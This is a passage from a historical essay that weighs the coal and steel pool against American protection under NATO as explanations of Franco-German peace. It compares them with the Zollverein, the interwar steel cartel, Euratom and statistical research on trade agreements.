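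Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier answer that in the early 1950s few people foresaw how long the American commitment to Europe would last, so France still needed a safeguard that did not depend on Washington. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists unreliable allies among the conditions that make binding attractive, but she also says the American presence made binding seem less risky to Germany's neighbours. Both can be true if France trusted the Americans enough to risk binding itself to Germany but not enough to rely on them permanently. In that case the pool's success depended partly on American protection, which the model leaves out.

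## Did NATO and the United States keep the peace instead?

In the early 1950s the United States did more than the coal and steel pool to keep France and West Germany at peace. American troops stayed on German soil, and France accepted a German army only once the Americans and British had committed to staying. How much the American presence has mattered since then is harder to judge, because France and Germany have never been without it.

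### American pressure before May 1950

Monnet's modernisation programme depended partly on American money, which gave Washington influence over French policy. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* reports that France obtained a credit line of 650 million dollars from the American Export-Import Bank after the war. Marshall aid followed in 1948. Recipient governments sold the American goods at home and put the proceeds into "counterpart funds", which they could spend only with American consent. In June 1948 Pierre Uri, an economist on Monnet's staff, noted that using this money meant accepting American direction over French investment and inflation policy.

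American control over France was far from complete. Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, recalled that the Russians could hardly believe France would obstruct the United States there without American approval, when it depended so heavily on American support. France did obstruct the United States, until the Americans made aid conditional on French consent to more German steel production.

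By late 1949 the United States wanted West Germany integrated into western Europe and wanted France to arrange it. In *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman*, Acheson (1949) argued that legal controls such as the Ruhr Authority were not enough, and that a German government that wanted to cooperate was a better safeguard. He doubted that the Allies would ever find a more democratic one than Adenauer's. He thought the 1920s had shown that such governments fall to extremists if they get too little support, so the Allies should show the Germans some good will before they had fully earned it. The United States, he wrote, "cannot give the lead".

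Acheson wanted France to bring West Germany into bodies such as the Council of Europe and wanted the Allies to interfere less in German domestic affairs. He did not ask for a coal and steel pool, which was France's answer to the American demand. In his note of 3 May 1950, which Acheson summarised for Washington, Monnet predicted that the United States would welcome a French proposal and observed that Americans doubted France's ability to lead.

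French steelmakers repeated a Communist claim that Washington had forced the plan on France in return for aid in Indochina. The same telegram makes this unlikely, since it shows American diplomats working out who had drafted the proposal after Schuman had announced it. Acheson had heard of it from Schuman only a day or two before the announcement. American support came quickly. In the US State Department's *US memorandum concerning the Schuman proposal* (1950), officials asked President Truman on 17 May to give the plan "a word of praise" at his press conference the next day.

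### American lawyers and the Ruhr

Some early critics said the pool would be a cartel under government patronage. Monnet's group replied in a memorandum that a cartel makes secret agreements to keep prices high and protect its members' positions, whereas the High Authority would work in public and aim to expand production.

Monnet needed American help to make good on that. Ruhr steel companies owned many of the coal mines, and a single agency sold the region's coal. In his memoirs, excerpted by CVCE (1997), he described his fear that the owners of Ruhr coke would again control French blast furnaces by rationing deliveries. He could not break up these firms himself, but the occupation authorities could.

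John McCloy, the American High Commissioner in Germany, favoured breaking up the German steel cartels and had hired Robert Bowie, a Harvard antitrust specialist, as his general counsel. Engelsberg Ideas' *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity* calls settling the cartel issue a precondition for the Schuman Plan and describes heavy resistance from German industry. Washington's request for German soldiers in September 1950 had also strengthened Germany's bargaining position. Le Monde reported that month that the plan's fate now depended on Germany.

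The deadlock lasted until 14 March 1951, when Adenauer accepted the Allied plan for the Ruhr. His chief negotiator, Walter Hallstein, immediately accepted the two articles on cartels and mergers, which Bowie had drafted. The six governments signed the treaty five weeks later.

*The United States and the Schuman Plan* concludes that the Community came from a bargain between West Germany and America rather than between France and West Germany. This goes too far, because the French devised the pool, and Adenauer welcomed it before the Americans had done anything for it. But on their own, the French could not have got German consent to the cartel articles. The study adds that the safeguards against steel firms owning coal mines and against a single sales agency proved both unnecessary and unenforceable. The Americans therefore mattered more in getting the treaty signed than in what happened to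 the Ruhr afterwards.

### From a treaty to an army

The United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. Under Article 5, they agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. But the article let each member decide what action was necessary, and it did not oblige the United States to keep troops in Europe.

The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13 on Acheson's assurance that the United States need not expect to send substantial numbers of troops. Reason's *Standing Guard Over Europe*, a critical account from 1984, reports that the two American divisions already in Germany, about 100,000 men, were due to leave after a peace treaty.

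The Korean War changed this. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, western governments feared a similar attack in divided Germany. ALCIDE Project's *The European Defense Community* lists 14 western divisions against 180 in the Soviet bloc. Many of the Soviet-bloc divisions were well below full strength, but western governments still had reason to worry. Truman decided to send four more divisions. The Senate agreed in April 1951 after a long debate, and said he should get Congress's approval before sending any more. By the end of that year about 200,000 more troops had left for Europe, which brought the total to 300,000.

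Schuman made his proposal after the United States had promised to help defend France but before it had sent an army. The French parliament approved the coal and steel treaty in December 1951, when most of that army had arrived. The case that American protection made the pool possible is therefore stronger for the ratification than for the proposal.

### What the European Defence Community would have merged

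In September 1950 the Americans asked for ten German divisions. France could not persuade its allies to drop the idea, but it could not accept a German national army either. Monnet again proposed a solution, taking a plan modelled on the coal and steel pool to the prime minister, René Pleven, who presented it to the National Assembly on 24 October (CVCE, 2011).

Pleven proposed a European army under a single political and military authority, with a European defence minister. German soldiers would serve in the smallest possible units, in practice battalions of about a thousand men, mixed with those of other countries. West Germany would have no defence ministry or general staff, while France and the other members would keep part of their forces under national control. Negotiating the plan would also postpone German rearmament, as Monnet wanted.

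American and British officers doubted that an army mixed at battalion level could fight. The Germans objected to terms that applied only to them. Negotiators had changed the plan a great deal by the time the six governments signed the treaty in May 1952. After the plan failed, they adopted quite a different one.

| | Pleven Plan, 1950 | Defence Community treaty, 1952 | Paris Agreements, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
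| Largest unit of one nationality | Battalion, about 1,000 men | Division, about 13,000 men | A national army |
| French forces | Partly merged | Merged, except those for overseas duties and a few others | Not merged |
| German general staff | None | None | None of the old kind; NATO would command in war |
| Control of arms production | European | Licence from a common executive | German renunciations, checked by inspectors |
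| West Germany in NATO | No | No | Yes |

The 1952 treaty would have merged about forty divisions into one army under a nine-member executive, the Commissariat, with a common budget. The army would have shared the Coal and Steel Community's court and assembly. Firms would have needed a licence from the Commissariat to make weapons, whereas the High Authority had no such licensing power.

But the licences applied to French weapons too. The treaty required a licence to produce more than 500 grams of plutonium a year, so France could not have built a nuclear bomb without one. France had proposed the plan to keep Germany from having a national army, but the final version would also have taken away much of France's own.

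### Why France rejected it

French governments put off a vote for more than two years because they expected to lose it. Meanwhile, the reasons for haste were disappearing, as Stalin died in March 1953 and the Korean War ended that July. The historian Mourlon-Druol puts this first among the reasons for the French rejection, noting that the fear that had produced the Pleven Plan had mostly faded by 1954.

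The philosopher Raymond Aron called the debate France's greatest political quarrel since the Dreyfus affair, the treason case that had split the country in the 1890s. De Gaulle and his supporters objected to giving up the national army, and Communists objected to an American-backed alliance against the Soviet Union. Others worried that Britain would stay out. The former prime minister Édouard Herriot told the Assembly that the treaty "would mean the end of France", according to *Final Vote*, a press report from the day. In December 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the treaty failed, but he did not win over its opponents.

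Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, asked the other five governments to make the treaty less supranational. They refused, and he declined to stake his government on it. On 30 August the Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to postpone the debate indefinitely, which killed the treaty. Mendès France and his cabinet abstained. CVCE (1997) explains that the Assembly never voted on the treaty itself. Four of the six countries had already ratified it, and Italy was about to. Time's *France* reports that Paul Reynaud, a former prime minister, protested that neither Pleven nor Schuman had had a chance to speak.

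The motion would have failed without the votes of the Communists and their allies, who held about a hundred seats and would have voted against any western army. Among the other opponents, some feared Germany, some mainly wanted to keep a French army, and some had both motives. The voting figures therefore do not support reading the vote as a French judgment that pooling armies was a bad way to restrain Germany.

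Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine argue, in the letters by Krotz and colleagues, that those who feared Germany had good reason to think a European army would let the Americans go home. They quote President Eisenhower, who expected that American troops could leave within four to eight years and did not think NATO itself would be needed "for longer than ten to twenty years".

### West Germany enters NATO

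Within two months of the vote, France had accepted something close to what it had refused in 1950. The day after the vote, NZ Press Association's *New Policy in Europe* reported that observers expected France to turn to Britain and the United States. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed bringing West Germany into NATO and into a revised version of an older defence pact. In September 1954 he promised to keep four British divisions and an air force on the continent for as long as most members of that pact wanted them there. Britain had refused to make any such promise to the European Defence Community. Dulles renewed the American commitment.

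The Paris Agreements, signed in October, included the limits on German forces and weapons that France wanted. The French parliament narrowly approved the agreements at the end of December, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

That same December Mendès France's government decided to build an atomic bomb. Sheetz and Haine quote him as saying the bomb "was to be the main difference between France and Germany". So by the end of 1954 France had allied troops in Germany, limits on German weapons and a plan for a weapon Germany could not have. The coal and steel pool had been operating for two years, and no French government had treated it as a substitute for any of these.

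### America as Europe's pacifier

The German journalist Josef Joffe argued in 1984 that the United States had protected western Europeans from one another as well as from the Soviet Union. Once the Americans guaranteed everyone's safety, France no longer had to ask whether a German gain in steel or trade might become a military threat. Joffe called the United States Europe's "pacifier". The Cato Institute's *Reaping What We've Sown in Europe*, a sceptical American commentary, explains that the recurring European problem goes away as long as the pacifier stays in.

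The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the best-known later version of the argument in *Why is Europe Peaceful Today?* (2010), which compares the United States to a night watchman. He argues that two NATO members are very unlikely to fight each other because the Americans "would not tolerate it", and that members need not worry much about outsiders such as Russia. He adds, as a less important reason, that helping the United States fight in places like Afghanistan kept European armies too busy to think about each other.

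The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Europe's peace rested on a settlement that took shape by 1963, under which American troops would stay, West Germany would have no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would accept a western presence in Berlin. Geir Lundestad, also a historian, argues that western Europeans had invited American leadership, and that Washington then promoted European integration because it would help contain both the Soviet Union and Germany. If he is right, the coal and steel pool and the American security guarantee were parts of one policy, and it makes little sense to ask which of them kept the peace alone.

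The Cato commentary also repeats Christopher Layne's view that American officials never meant Europe to become autonomous and made sure that its attempts at common defence failed. The European Defence Community fits this view poorly, because Washington pressed hard for it, partly in the hope of bringing troops home, and it was the French parliament that stopped it.

Greece and Turkey are the one serious test of the argument that the United States would not tolerate a war between allies. Both joined NATO in 1952. In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after the Greek military government had backed a coup there, and Greek and Turkish soldiers fought each other on the island. They did not go to full-scale war, which is some evidence for the argument. But the two countries have continued to arm against each other and have come close to fighting since. A shared protector can evidently limit a quarrel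 without ending it, so American protection probably does not explain why the Franco-German quarrel ended. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the United States had far more troops in West Germany than in Greece or Turkey.

### The Soviet Union, a divided Germany and the bomb

Three other military circumstances could have kept France and Germany at peace. Both feared the Soviet Union, and a war between them would have left both open to Soviet attack. Germany was divided, so West Germany had about 50 million people in 1950 to France's 42 million, a much smaller lead than Germany had before the war. And from 1960 France had nuclear weapons, which made a German invasion close to suicidal.

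Some people, including Mearsheimer, thought the structure of the cold war was peaceful because they thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. Van Evera disputes this view in *Primed for Peace*. Those who held it expected trouble in Europe once the Soviet Union was gone.

The possible causes did not all operate at the same time:

| | 1945–51 | 1952–59 | 1960–90 | Since 1991 |
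|---|---|---|---|---|
| American troops in Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but fewer |
| Coal and steel pool or its successors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though Russia has been a growing threat since 2014 |
| Divided Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| French nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Germany reunited in October 1990 and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, so two of the causes disappeared almost together. France now had a neighbour of about 80 million people, and the two countries no longer shared an enemy, yet the peace held. Neither the Soviet threat nor German division can therefore have been necessary for peace by then, although both may have mattered earlier. In discussing the Soviet collapse, Mearsheimer points out that Europe's great powers had defeated dangerous states before, such as Napoleonic France, and had soon gone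 back to competing with each other.

American troops are the only item on the list that was there throughout. This supports the pacifier thesis, but troops that mattered in 1952 need not have mattered in 2000. After 1960, France's own nuclear weapons could have replaced American protection against Germany. They would not have protected Germany from France, but by then few Germans thought they needed that.

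### Three replies

The first reply, from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, is that few people in the early 1950s expected a lasting American commitment. The Senate debate and Eisenhower's plans support this. It explains why a prudent French government would also have wanted the pool, but it does not show that the pool kept the peace, because the Americans stayed.

France also distrusted NATO. Rosato, in his reply to his critics, says the French wanted the revised defence pact of 1954 partly because they could turn it into an integrated European force if the Americans left. In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told the Americans to remove their bases from French soil. France's relations with West Germany survived. But American soldiers remained on the German side of the Rhine, where, according to Joffe, they mattered most to France.

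The third reply is that if European integration had been a by-product of the Soviet threat, it should have weakened in the 1990s. Instead, the members agreed at Maastricht in 1991 to create the European Union and a common currency. Sheetz and Haine think that France wanted this mainly to bind a reunited Germany. Rosato answers that the plans predated reunification, that Russian troops did not finish leaving Germany until 1994, and that prosperity gave governments no reason to stop.

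Almost any outcome in the 1990s would have fitted Rosato's answer, so it isn't much of a prediction. Maastricht is stronger evidence against the Soviet explanation than against the American one, however, because the United States also stayed in Europe after 1991. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that it would leave and that Europe's big powers would start competing again. Because the United States stayed, his second prediction was never tested.

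He rejects the claim that the European Union keeps the peace. He says it has no army of its own, its members break its rules, and Russia is outside it. He also cites surveys from 2004 in which only about one person in ten in Britain, France, Germany and Italy put a European identity ahead of a national one. These surveys are weaker evidence than he suggests, because more than half of the French respondents said they felt both French and European, and people can lose interest in fighting Germans while still feeling French. His point about Russia is better, but it concerns peace between Germany and Russia rather than between Germany and France.

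Some people doubt that either institution is still needed. In *Is European Integration Still a Question of War and Peace?* (Dempsey 2012), a collection of short expert answers, Stephen Szabo wrote that a major war in Europe seemed remote "with or without the European Union", though he thought the Union still reduced the incentives for conflict. French public opinion also suggests that the need has faded. In the early 1950s, according to Norrin Ripsman, 55 percent of French people with an opinion opposed even cordial relations with West Germany. By 1972 more than 85 percent thought that Germany was no longer a threat, and in 1989 80 percent favoured German reunification within European institutions. If fear had largely gone by 1972, the pool and the guarantee probably contributed most to peace in the first twenty years.

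### How the guarantee and the pool worked together

Many writers combine the two explanations, arguing that American protection made it safe for France to share its industries with Germany, while the pool made Germany's recovery acceptable. The Bulwark's *A Nonsensical Case Against NATO* makes the first point, crediting NATO with giving suspicious Europeans the confidence to cooperate.

The order of events fits a combination of American protection and pooling better than either explanation alone. The United States signed a defence treaty in 1949, then demanded German recovery. France, now under American protection, offered to pool coal and steel. When the United States sent an army and demanded German soldiers, France offered to pool armies too. It dropped that plan when it might have let the Americans leave, and accepted German soldiers inside NATO instead.

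The guarantee seems to have been enough for Norway and Denmark, which Germany had also invaded. Norway, occupied from 1940 to 1945, agreed to West Germany's entry into NATO and has never joined the Coal and Steel Community or its successors. Denmark joined them only in 1973. Both countries have lived at peace with Germany. However, neither had a say in the Ruhr or a zone of occupation in Germany, and neither could have held up German recovery as France could.

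The pool's contribution was therefore probably political. Without it, France would still have been very unlikely to attack West Germany, but it would have had more reason to delay ending the occupation and to oppose German industry at every step. West Germany would have recovered more slowly and with more resentment. The peace would have been worse, and perhaps less stable, but the American army would have been an obstacle to war.

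This view also has a weakness, because Schuman made his offer when American plans still assumed the troops in Germany would leave. He may have been relying on the occupation, which nobody expected to end soon, or on the 1949 treaty. Or he may have thought the pool was worth the risk without either. The documents so far do not settle which.

### The American guarantee in doubt, 2025 and 2026

Mearsheimer said in 2010 that nobody could know whether he was right until all American troops had left Europe and NATO had disbanded. Neither has happened, but since 2025 European governments have had more reason to doubt the American guarantee than at any time since it began, and Germany has started to rearm on a large scale.

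In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. In February his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told allies that the United States could no longer focus primarily on European security. That October the US Army said it would not replace a brigade that was leaving eastern Europe. Congress responded by making it harder to cut the number of American troops in Europe below 76,000. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on several allies that opposed him over Greenland, then withdrew the threat. In the pacifier thesis, the danger was that the Americans would leave, and the possibility that they would claim an ally's territory was not considered.

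Germany reacted first. On the night he won the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz said that Europe should achieve independence from the United States step by step. In March parliament changed the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the limit on government borrowing. Merz then promised to make the German army the strongest conventional force in Europe. The 2026 budget set aside about 108 billion euros for defence, and the government planned for about 150 billion by 2029. France was aiming for 64 billion in 2027. The two budgets do not cover exactly the same spending, but Germany plans to spend more than twice as much as France. That is a wider lead than it had in steel in 1960.

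Troop numbers are growing more slowly. Germany had about 180,000 active soldiers in 2025 and wants 260,000 by 2035. Even that target is well below the 370,000 ceiling it accepted on reunification.

French governments have mostly encouraged this, a striking change from 1950. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on using French nuclear weapons to protect allies, after Merz asked for talks on the subject. A year later he announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and include Germany and other allies in its nuclear exercises, but that the French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. Macron also raised French defence spending, but France's debt limits how far it can keep up.

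France and Germany have clashed over industry. They had planned a joint fighter aircraft with Spain, but the French firm Dassault and the Franco-German firm Airbus could not agree on who should lead it, and the governments missed their own end-of-2025 deadline for settling the dispute. Monnet also faced Franco-German industrial rivalry, though the two countries are now arguing over who gets to make the weapons rather than whether Germany may have them.

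The explanations lead to different expectations about what should happen when the American commitment weakens:

| Explanation | What one would expect | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| American pacifier | France and others fear German arms and prepare against them; Germany considers its own bomb | France has encouraged German spending, and Germany has sought French protection instead of a bomb |
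| Shared institutions | Governments rearm together, and nobody fears Germany much | The European Union agreed on 150 billion euros of defence loans in 2025, but Germany pays for its own forces nationally |
| Common enemy | Cooperation grows as the threat does | Cooperation has grown since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| French nuclear weapons | France can live with a much stronger German army | It has done so |

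The pacifier thesis has done worst so far, but it has not had a fair test. Most of the American troops are still in Europe, and Russia is again a common enemy, so France has good reasons to want a strong Germany whatever the Americans do. In his lecture, Mearsheimer named trouble between Russia and Ukraine as the greatest danger to Europe and expected no wider war as long as the Americans stayed, and that forecast has held up.

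In 2019 the American historian Robert Kagan warned in *Foreign Affairs* that the old fear of Germany could return if the American guarantee and free trade gave way and nationalism revived. Early in 2026 Liana Fix, a German analyst in Washington, argued in the same magazine that neighbours may come to resent and fear German military power, and that Germany should tie its forces more closely into European structures to prevent this. Her proposal resembles the one Monnet gave Pleven in 1950, and anyone who wants to keep a national army would raise the same objection to it.

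A clearer test would come if the Americans left while the Russian threat faded. France would then face a Germany with a much larger army and no outside protector to restrain it. If the two countries stayed friendly, the case for the European institutions, or for a lasting change in what French and German people want, would be much stronger than it is now.

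## Have other shared industries or trade pacts prevented war?

The Americans may stay in Europe for decades, so the Franco-German record alone may never show how much of the peace came from the pool. Other arrangements for sharing tariffs, mines and markets have a discouraging record. Members of a German customs union fought one another in 1866. French and German firms owned mines in each other's countries before the First World War, and French and German steelmakers divided up the market from 1926, before the Second. Euratom's members have kept the peace, but they began as the same six countries as the pool, under the same American protection, so their example adds little evidence.

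Statistical studies find less fighting between members of the same trade pact, but this may be partly because the countries that sign such pacts are already friendly.

### The Zollverein and the war of 1866

The Zollverein began on 1 January 1834 with eighteen German states. Ploeckl (2020), in *A novel institution*, calls it the first international customs union. Its members charged the same tariff at the outer border, traded freely with one another, and divided the tariff revenue by population. Prussia had 15 million of the union's 23.5 million inhabitants.

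The smaller states badly needed the money. According to Friedrich Lenger's encyclopedia article *Zollverein*, running customs posts had used up about all the tariff income of two Hessian states before 1830. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that tax revenue rose by 71 percent between 1834 and 1843 while the population grew by 22 percent, and that Bavaria's customs income almost doubled. Prussians bought more taxed goods per head than their neighbours, so sharing revenue by population moved money from Prussia to the other states.

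The Zollverein had no executive and, according to Ohio University's *Zollverein*, no central bureaucracy. Each state collected the duties itself and sent delegates to watch its partners' customs offices. Every state had one vote in the congress that set the tariff, and any member could block a change. Hancock, in *Uniting the Germans*, thinks this equality hid a good deal of Prussian power, because each state had to adopt Prussia's tariff before it got its vote.

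Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's second example of institutional binding is the Zollverein, which she says the smaller states used to constrain Prussia while Austria was still the stronger military power. In Ploeckl's bargaining model, Prussia was in charge. Each state that joined made staying out worse for the rest, so Prussia negotiated with them one at a time and got them to join on terms that cost Prussia less. Events before 1834 fit his account better. Several states had set up rival customs unions, which collected little money, and most of their members then turned to Prussia.

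Later events also suggest that the wrong members had the most to lose from leaving. The Zollverein treaties ran for fixed terms. In August 1862 Prussia signed a low-tariff treaty with France despite considerable opposition from its partners, and in December 1863 it gave notice that it would let the Zollverein lapse in 1865. Lenger writes that the other states resented this but needed the Prussian market, so they renewed on Prussia's terms.

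Austria and Prussia went to war the next year. They were competing to lead Germany and had quarrelled over Schleswig-Holstein, which they had taken from Denmark. Tariffs played little part. When Prussian troops entered Holstein, Austria asked the German Confederation, a defence league separate from the Zollverein and with a federal army, to mobilise against Prussia. Most members voted for this on 14 June 1866. Two days later Prussia invaded Saxony, Hanover and Hesse-Cassel, all Zollverein members. It beat Austria in early July and then annexed Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau and Frankfurt.

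Saxony was among the members most dependent on the Prussian market, and it fought Prussia anyway. Lenger also points out that the customs union kept operating during the war. Evidently, a trade arrangement can be useful enough to survive a war between its members and still fail to prevent it.

Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, then used the Zollverein to complete his victory. *Der deutsche Zollverein* (Sturmhoefel, 1906) describes how Prussia replaced unanimity with majority voting in 1867 and made the union's survival depend on military reform in the southern states. Baden agreed readily. Bavaria and Württemberg resisted until their merchants and manufacturers demanded that they accept. In 1870 all three fought beside Prussia against France.

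Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calls the Zollverein a "halfway mechanism" that failed because its members' armies stayed largely separate. But France and West Germany also kept separate armies after 1954, so that does not distinguish the two cases. Prussia's position seems more important. Prussia was larger than all its partners combined and could gain by threatening to leave, whereas West Germany was only somewhat larger than France. The outside power that was supposed to restrain Prussia was also its rival for control of Germany, and lost that contest.

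### Mines and mills across the border before 1914

French and German heavy industry depended on each other before 1914, but the two countries still went to war. The Institute of Economics (1925), an American research body, described the coal of the Ruhr and the ore of Lorraine as parts of one "highly integrated industrial system" that the war had broken up. French exports of iron ore to Germany rose from 1.7 million tons in 1909 to 2.8 million in 1912. German coal exports to France nearly doubled over the same period, to 5.7 million tons.

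Firms also bought property across the border. August Thyssen, Krupp and Hugo Stinnes acquired ore fields in Normandy or French Lorraine. The French de Wendel family ran ironworks on both sides of the frontier and owned a coal mine near the Ruhr. There was joint ownership of particular mines and mills, but no joint control of the industry. No treaty protected the owners, who relied on the courts and government of the country where their property lay.

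According to the binding theory, such investments should discourage war because their owners would lose them in one. But Germany could recover its investments by force, and investing in French ore had shown German industry what was worth taking. In 1914 the German army quickly seized the Briey basin in French Lorraine, which had produced about 70 percent of France's iron ore, and held it until the end of the war. That September the German chancellor's list of war aims included keeping Briey permanently, and the main German business associations petitioned for the same thing in 1915.

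The war did hurt the owners. According to Thyssenkrupp's company history, it abruptly halted Thyssen's expansion abroad, and he lost many of his foreign interests. According to the nationalist politician Heinrich Class, Stinnes told him in 1911 that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. But the Kaiser and his generals, many of whom expected to win quickly, went to war without asking the steelmakers.

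This case is also evidence that trade alone is not enough to secure peace, since western European economies depended on each other more then than when the Community began.

### The steel cartel of 1926

In September 1926 the steelmakers of Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar formed the International Steel Cartel. TIME's *Business* reported that the Rhineland magnates had reached agreement in Brussels after two years of on-and-off talks. The cartel set total steel output every three months, and each country had a fixed share. German mills got about two-fifths and French mills nearly a third. A national group that exceeded its quota paid four dollars a ton into a common fund, and groups that fell short received compensation.

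Many people hoped the cartel would help reconcile France and Germany. It followed the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western border. Its chairman, the Luxembourg steelmaker Emil Mayrisch, also founded a committee to improve understanding between the two countries.

Only the firms could enforce the quotas, and they did it badly. German mills exceeded theirs from the start, paid most of the fines, and soon got the penalty reduced. The cartel broke down when demand collapsed in the Depression. Steelmakers revived it in 1933, the year Hitler took power, but only for exports, so German mills could sell as much steel as they liked to German arms factories. The revived cartel worked well commercially for several years, expanded to include Britain, and ended when war broke out in September 1939.

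The German government, meanwhile, was trying to depend less on its neighbours. Under the Four-Year Plan of 1936 it promoted domestic raw materials, and the next year it founded the state-owned Reichswerke Hermann Göring to smelt low-grade German ore that the Ruhr firms considered uneconomic. Germany regained access to the French ore fields after it occupied France in 1940.

The High Authority could have issued a binding opinion against a subsidised project like the Reichswerke. The cartel had no such power, and its members had no reason to want it. But Hitler had already left the League of Nations and openly broken the Versailles treaty, so it is very unlikely that he would have closed a steelworks because the High Authority objected.

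### Euratom

The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, and it took effect the following January. In some ways it was stricter than the 1951 coal and steel treaty. Euratom owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, and a supply agency had first claim on uranium that the members produced. If a firm diverted nuclear material, Euratom's Commission could take the material away or put the firm under outside management for up to four months, powers the High Authority did not have over steelmakers.

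But Euratom inspectors checked only whether material was used as its owner had declared, not whether that use was peaceful. Article 84 of the treaty also exempted material from inspection once it was being processed for defence or was in a military establishment. France could therefore make plutonium for its bomb without breaking the treaty. It also disregarded the supply agency's monopoly, and the European Court ruled against it for this in 1971.

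West Germany did not build a bomb, but it had promised in 1954, before Euratom existed, not to make one on its own soil. Euratom later helped verify that promise. When West Germany joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, it accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency through an arrangement that kept Euratom's inspectors involved.

France and Germany stayed at peace even though France had nuclear weapons that neither Euratom nor the Community controlled. It is hard to argue from this that shared control of the most dangerous material was necessary for peace.

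### What the Community had that the others lacked

The four cases and the Community compare as follows:

| Case | What members shared | Who could enforce the rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollverein, from 1834 | A tariff, its revenue and a free market | Each state for itself, though Prussia could threaten to leave | Prussia fought fellow members in 1866 and annexed several |
| Cross-border holdings before 1914 | Ownership of some mines and mills | National courts and governments | War in 1914 |
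| Steel cartel, 1926–39 | Output quotas, later export quotas | The firms, through fines | War in 1939 |
| Euratom, since 1958 | Civil nuclear material and its inspection | A Commission and Court, but not over defence material | Peace, though France built a bomb |
| Coal and Steel Community, 1952–2002 | A market in coal and steel, with rules on prices and cartels | The High Authority and Court, with weak powers over governments | Peace |

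The Community had an executive that governments could not instruct and a court that could rule against them. Its treaty ran for fifty years, so no member could hold up a renewal every decade or so as Prussia had. None of the arrangements that ended in war had any of these features.

The features did not necessarily keep the peace, because none of the three wars began over the goods that the countries shared. If a High Authority had run the Zollverein, Prussia could not have bullied its partners over the French treaty, but the Authority would have had no say over Schleswig-Holstein and no troops to stop Prussia. Guaranteed access to ore before 1914 might have removed one of Germany's war aims, but the war started over Serbia, and that aim was first written down after the fighting had begun.

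The successful cases shared more than their rules. Both Euratom and the Community consisted of democracies that feared the Soviet Union and had American troops nearby. With so few cases, the rules and these other conditions fit the outcome equally well.

### What the statistics say about trade pacts

Political scientists have tried to overcome the small number of cases by studying many countries at once. *International Trade and Conflict* (Mansfield, 2021) counts three waves of research on trade and conflict since 1980. Most of these studies treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation. They record whether the pair had a militarised dispute, in which a government threatened, displayed or used force, and estimate how the risk changes with trade, alliances, distance and type of government.

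Edward Mansfield, Jon Pevehouse and David Bearce studied preferential trade agreements, which give members better access to one another's markets than outsiders get. According to Ohio State University's *Trade Agreements Help Prevent Military Conflicts, Study Shows* (2000), they examined agreements set up between 1950 and 1985 and found that members of the same agreement were 30 to 45 percent less likely to get into a military dispute with each other. Only 2 percent of disputes between members became wars, compared with 11 percent of disputes between other pairs of countries. The result held whether or not the countries were allies or democracies. The announcement also lists the North American Free Trade Agreement among the pacts studied, which cannot be right because that agreement dates from the 1990s.

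Together, these figures imply that members fought about 90 percent fewer wars, because they had 45 percent fewer disputes and those disputes were less than a fifth as likely to become wars. But wars between members are so rare that the 2 percent figure must rest on a handful of cases. El Salvador and Honduras, both in the Central American Common Market, fought a brief war in 1969. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, less than two years after a free-trade agreement between them took effect.

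In *Trade Blocs, Trade Flows, and International Conflict*, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2000) found that since the Second World War, trade had little effect on disputes between countries without a common trade agreement, but the risk of disputes between members of the same agreement fell markedly as their trade grew. Their explanation is that a formal agreement makes countries expect the gains from trade to last, so they have more to lose by fighting. This supports the idea behind the Community, where France and Germany had both an agreement and growing trade.

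*Regionalism and conflict* (2016) models three countries that import from one another, two of which may go to war. In the model, a trade agreement makes war less likely between its members but more likely between a member and a country left out. *Insiders versus Outsiders* similarly argues that excluded countries may see an agreement as a threat, and notes that little research has looked at them. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Alexander Montgomery argued in 2012 that agreements can also cause distrust between members by making some more central and powerful than others, a description that fits the Zollverein.

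### Does the design of the institution matter?

Some trade pacts only cut tariffs, while others have councils, courts and common policies. For *Designing for Peace* (2007), Yoram Haftel built a dataset on how regional economic organisations differed in the 1980s and 1990s. His regressions compared regions rather than pairs of countries. Violent conflict was lower in regions whose organisations covered a wide range of economic activity, and in those whose organisations held regular meetings of senior officials. Haftel's explanation is that regular meetings help leaders learn more about each other's intentions and come to trust each other.

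His finding only partly supports the coal and steel model. The Community covered only two industries, although the common market that followed in 1958 was much broader. The Council of Ministers brought national ministers together regularly, but the High Authority's designers had not seen this as the important part of the plan.

In a 2012 article on trade, conflict and political integration, Vincent Vicard distinguished shallow trade agreements from deep ones, such as customs unions and common markets. Using data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, he found that only the deep agreements made war between members less likely. He thinks this is because they create political institutions in which governments can settle disputes. The Zollverein was a deep agreement by this standard, since it had a common tariff and a congress, but it did not prevent the war of 1866. Vicard's finding allows for such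 exceptions because it concerns only the likelihood of war, and his data start almost a century later.

### Trade, democracy and their critics

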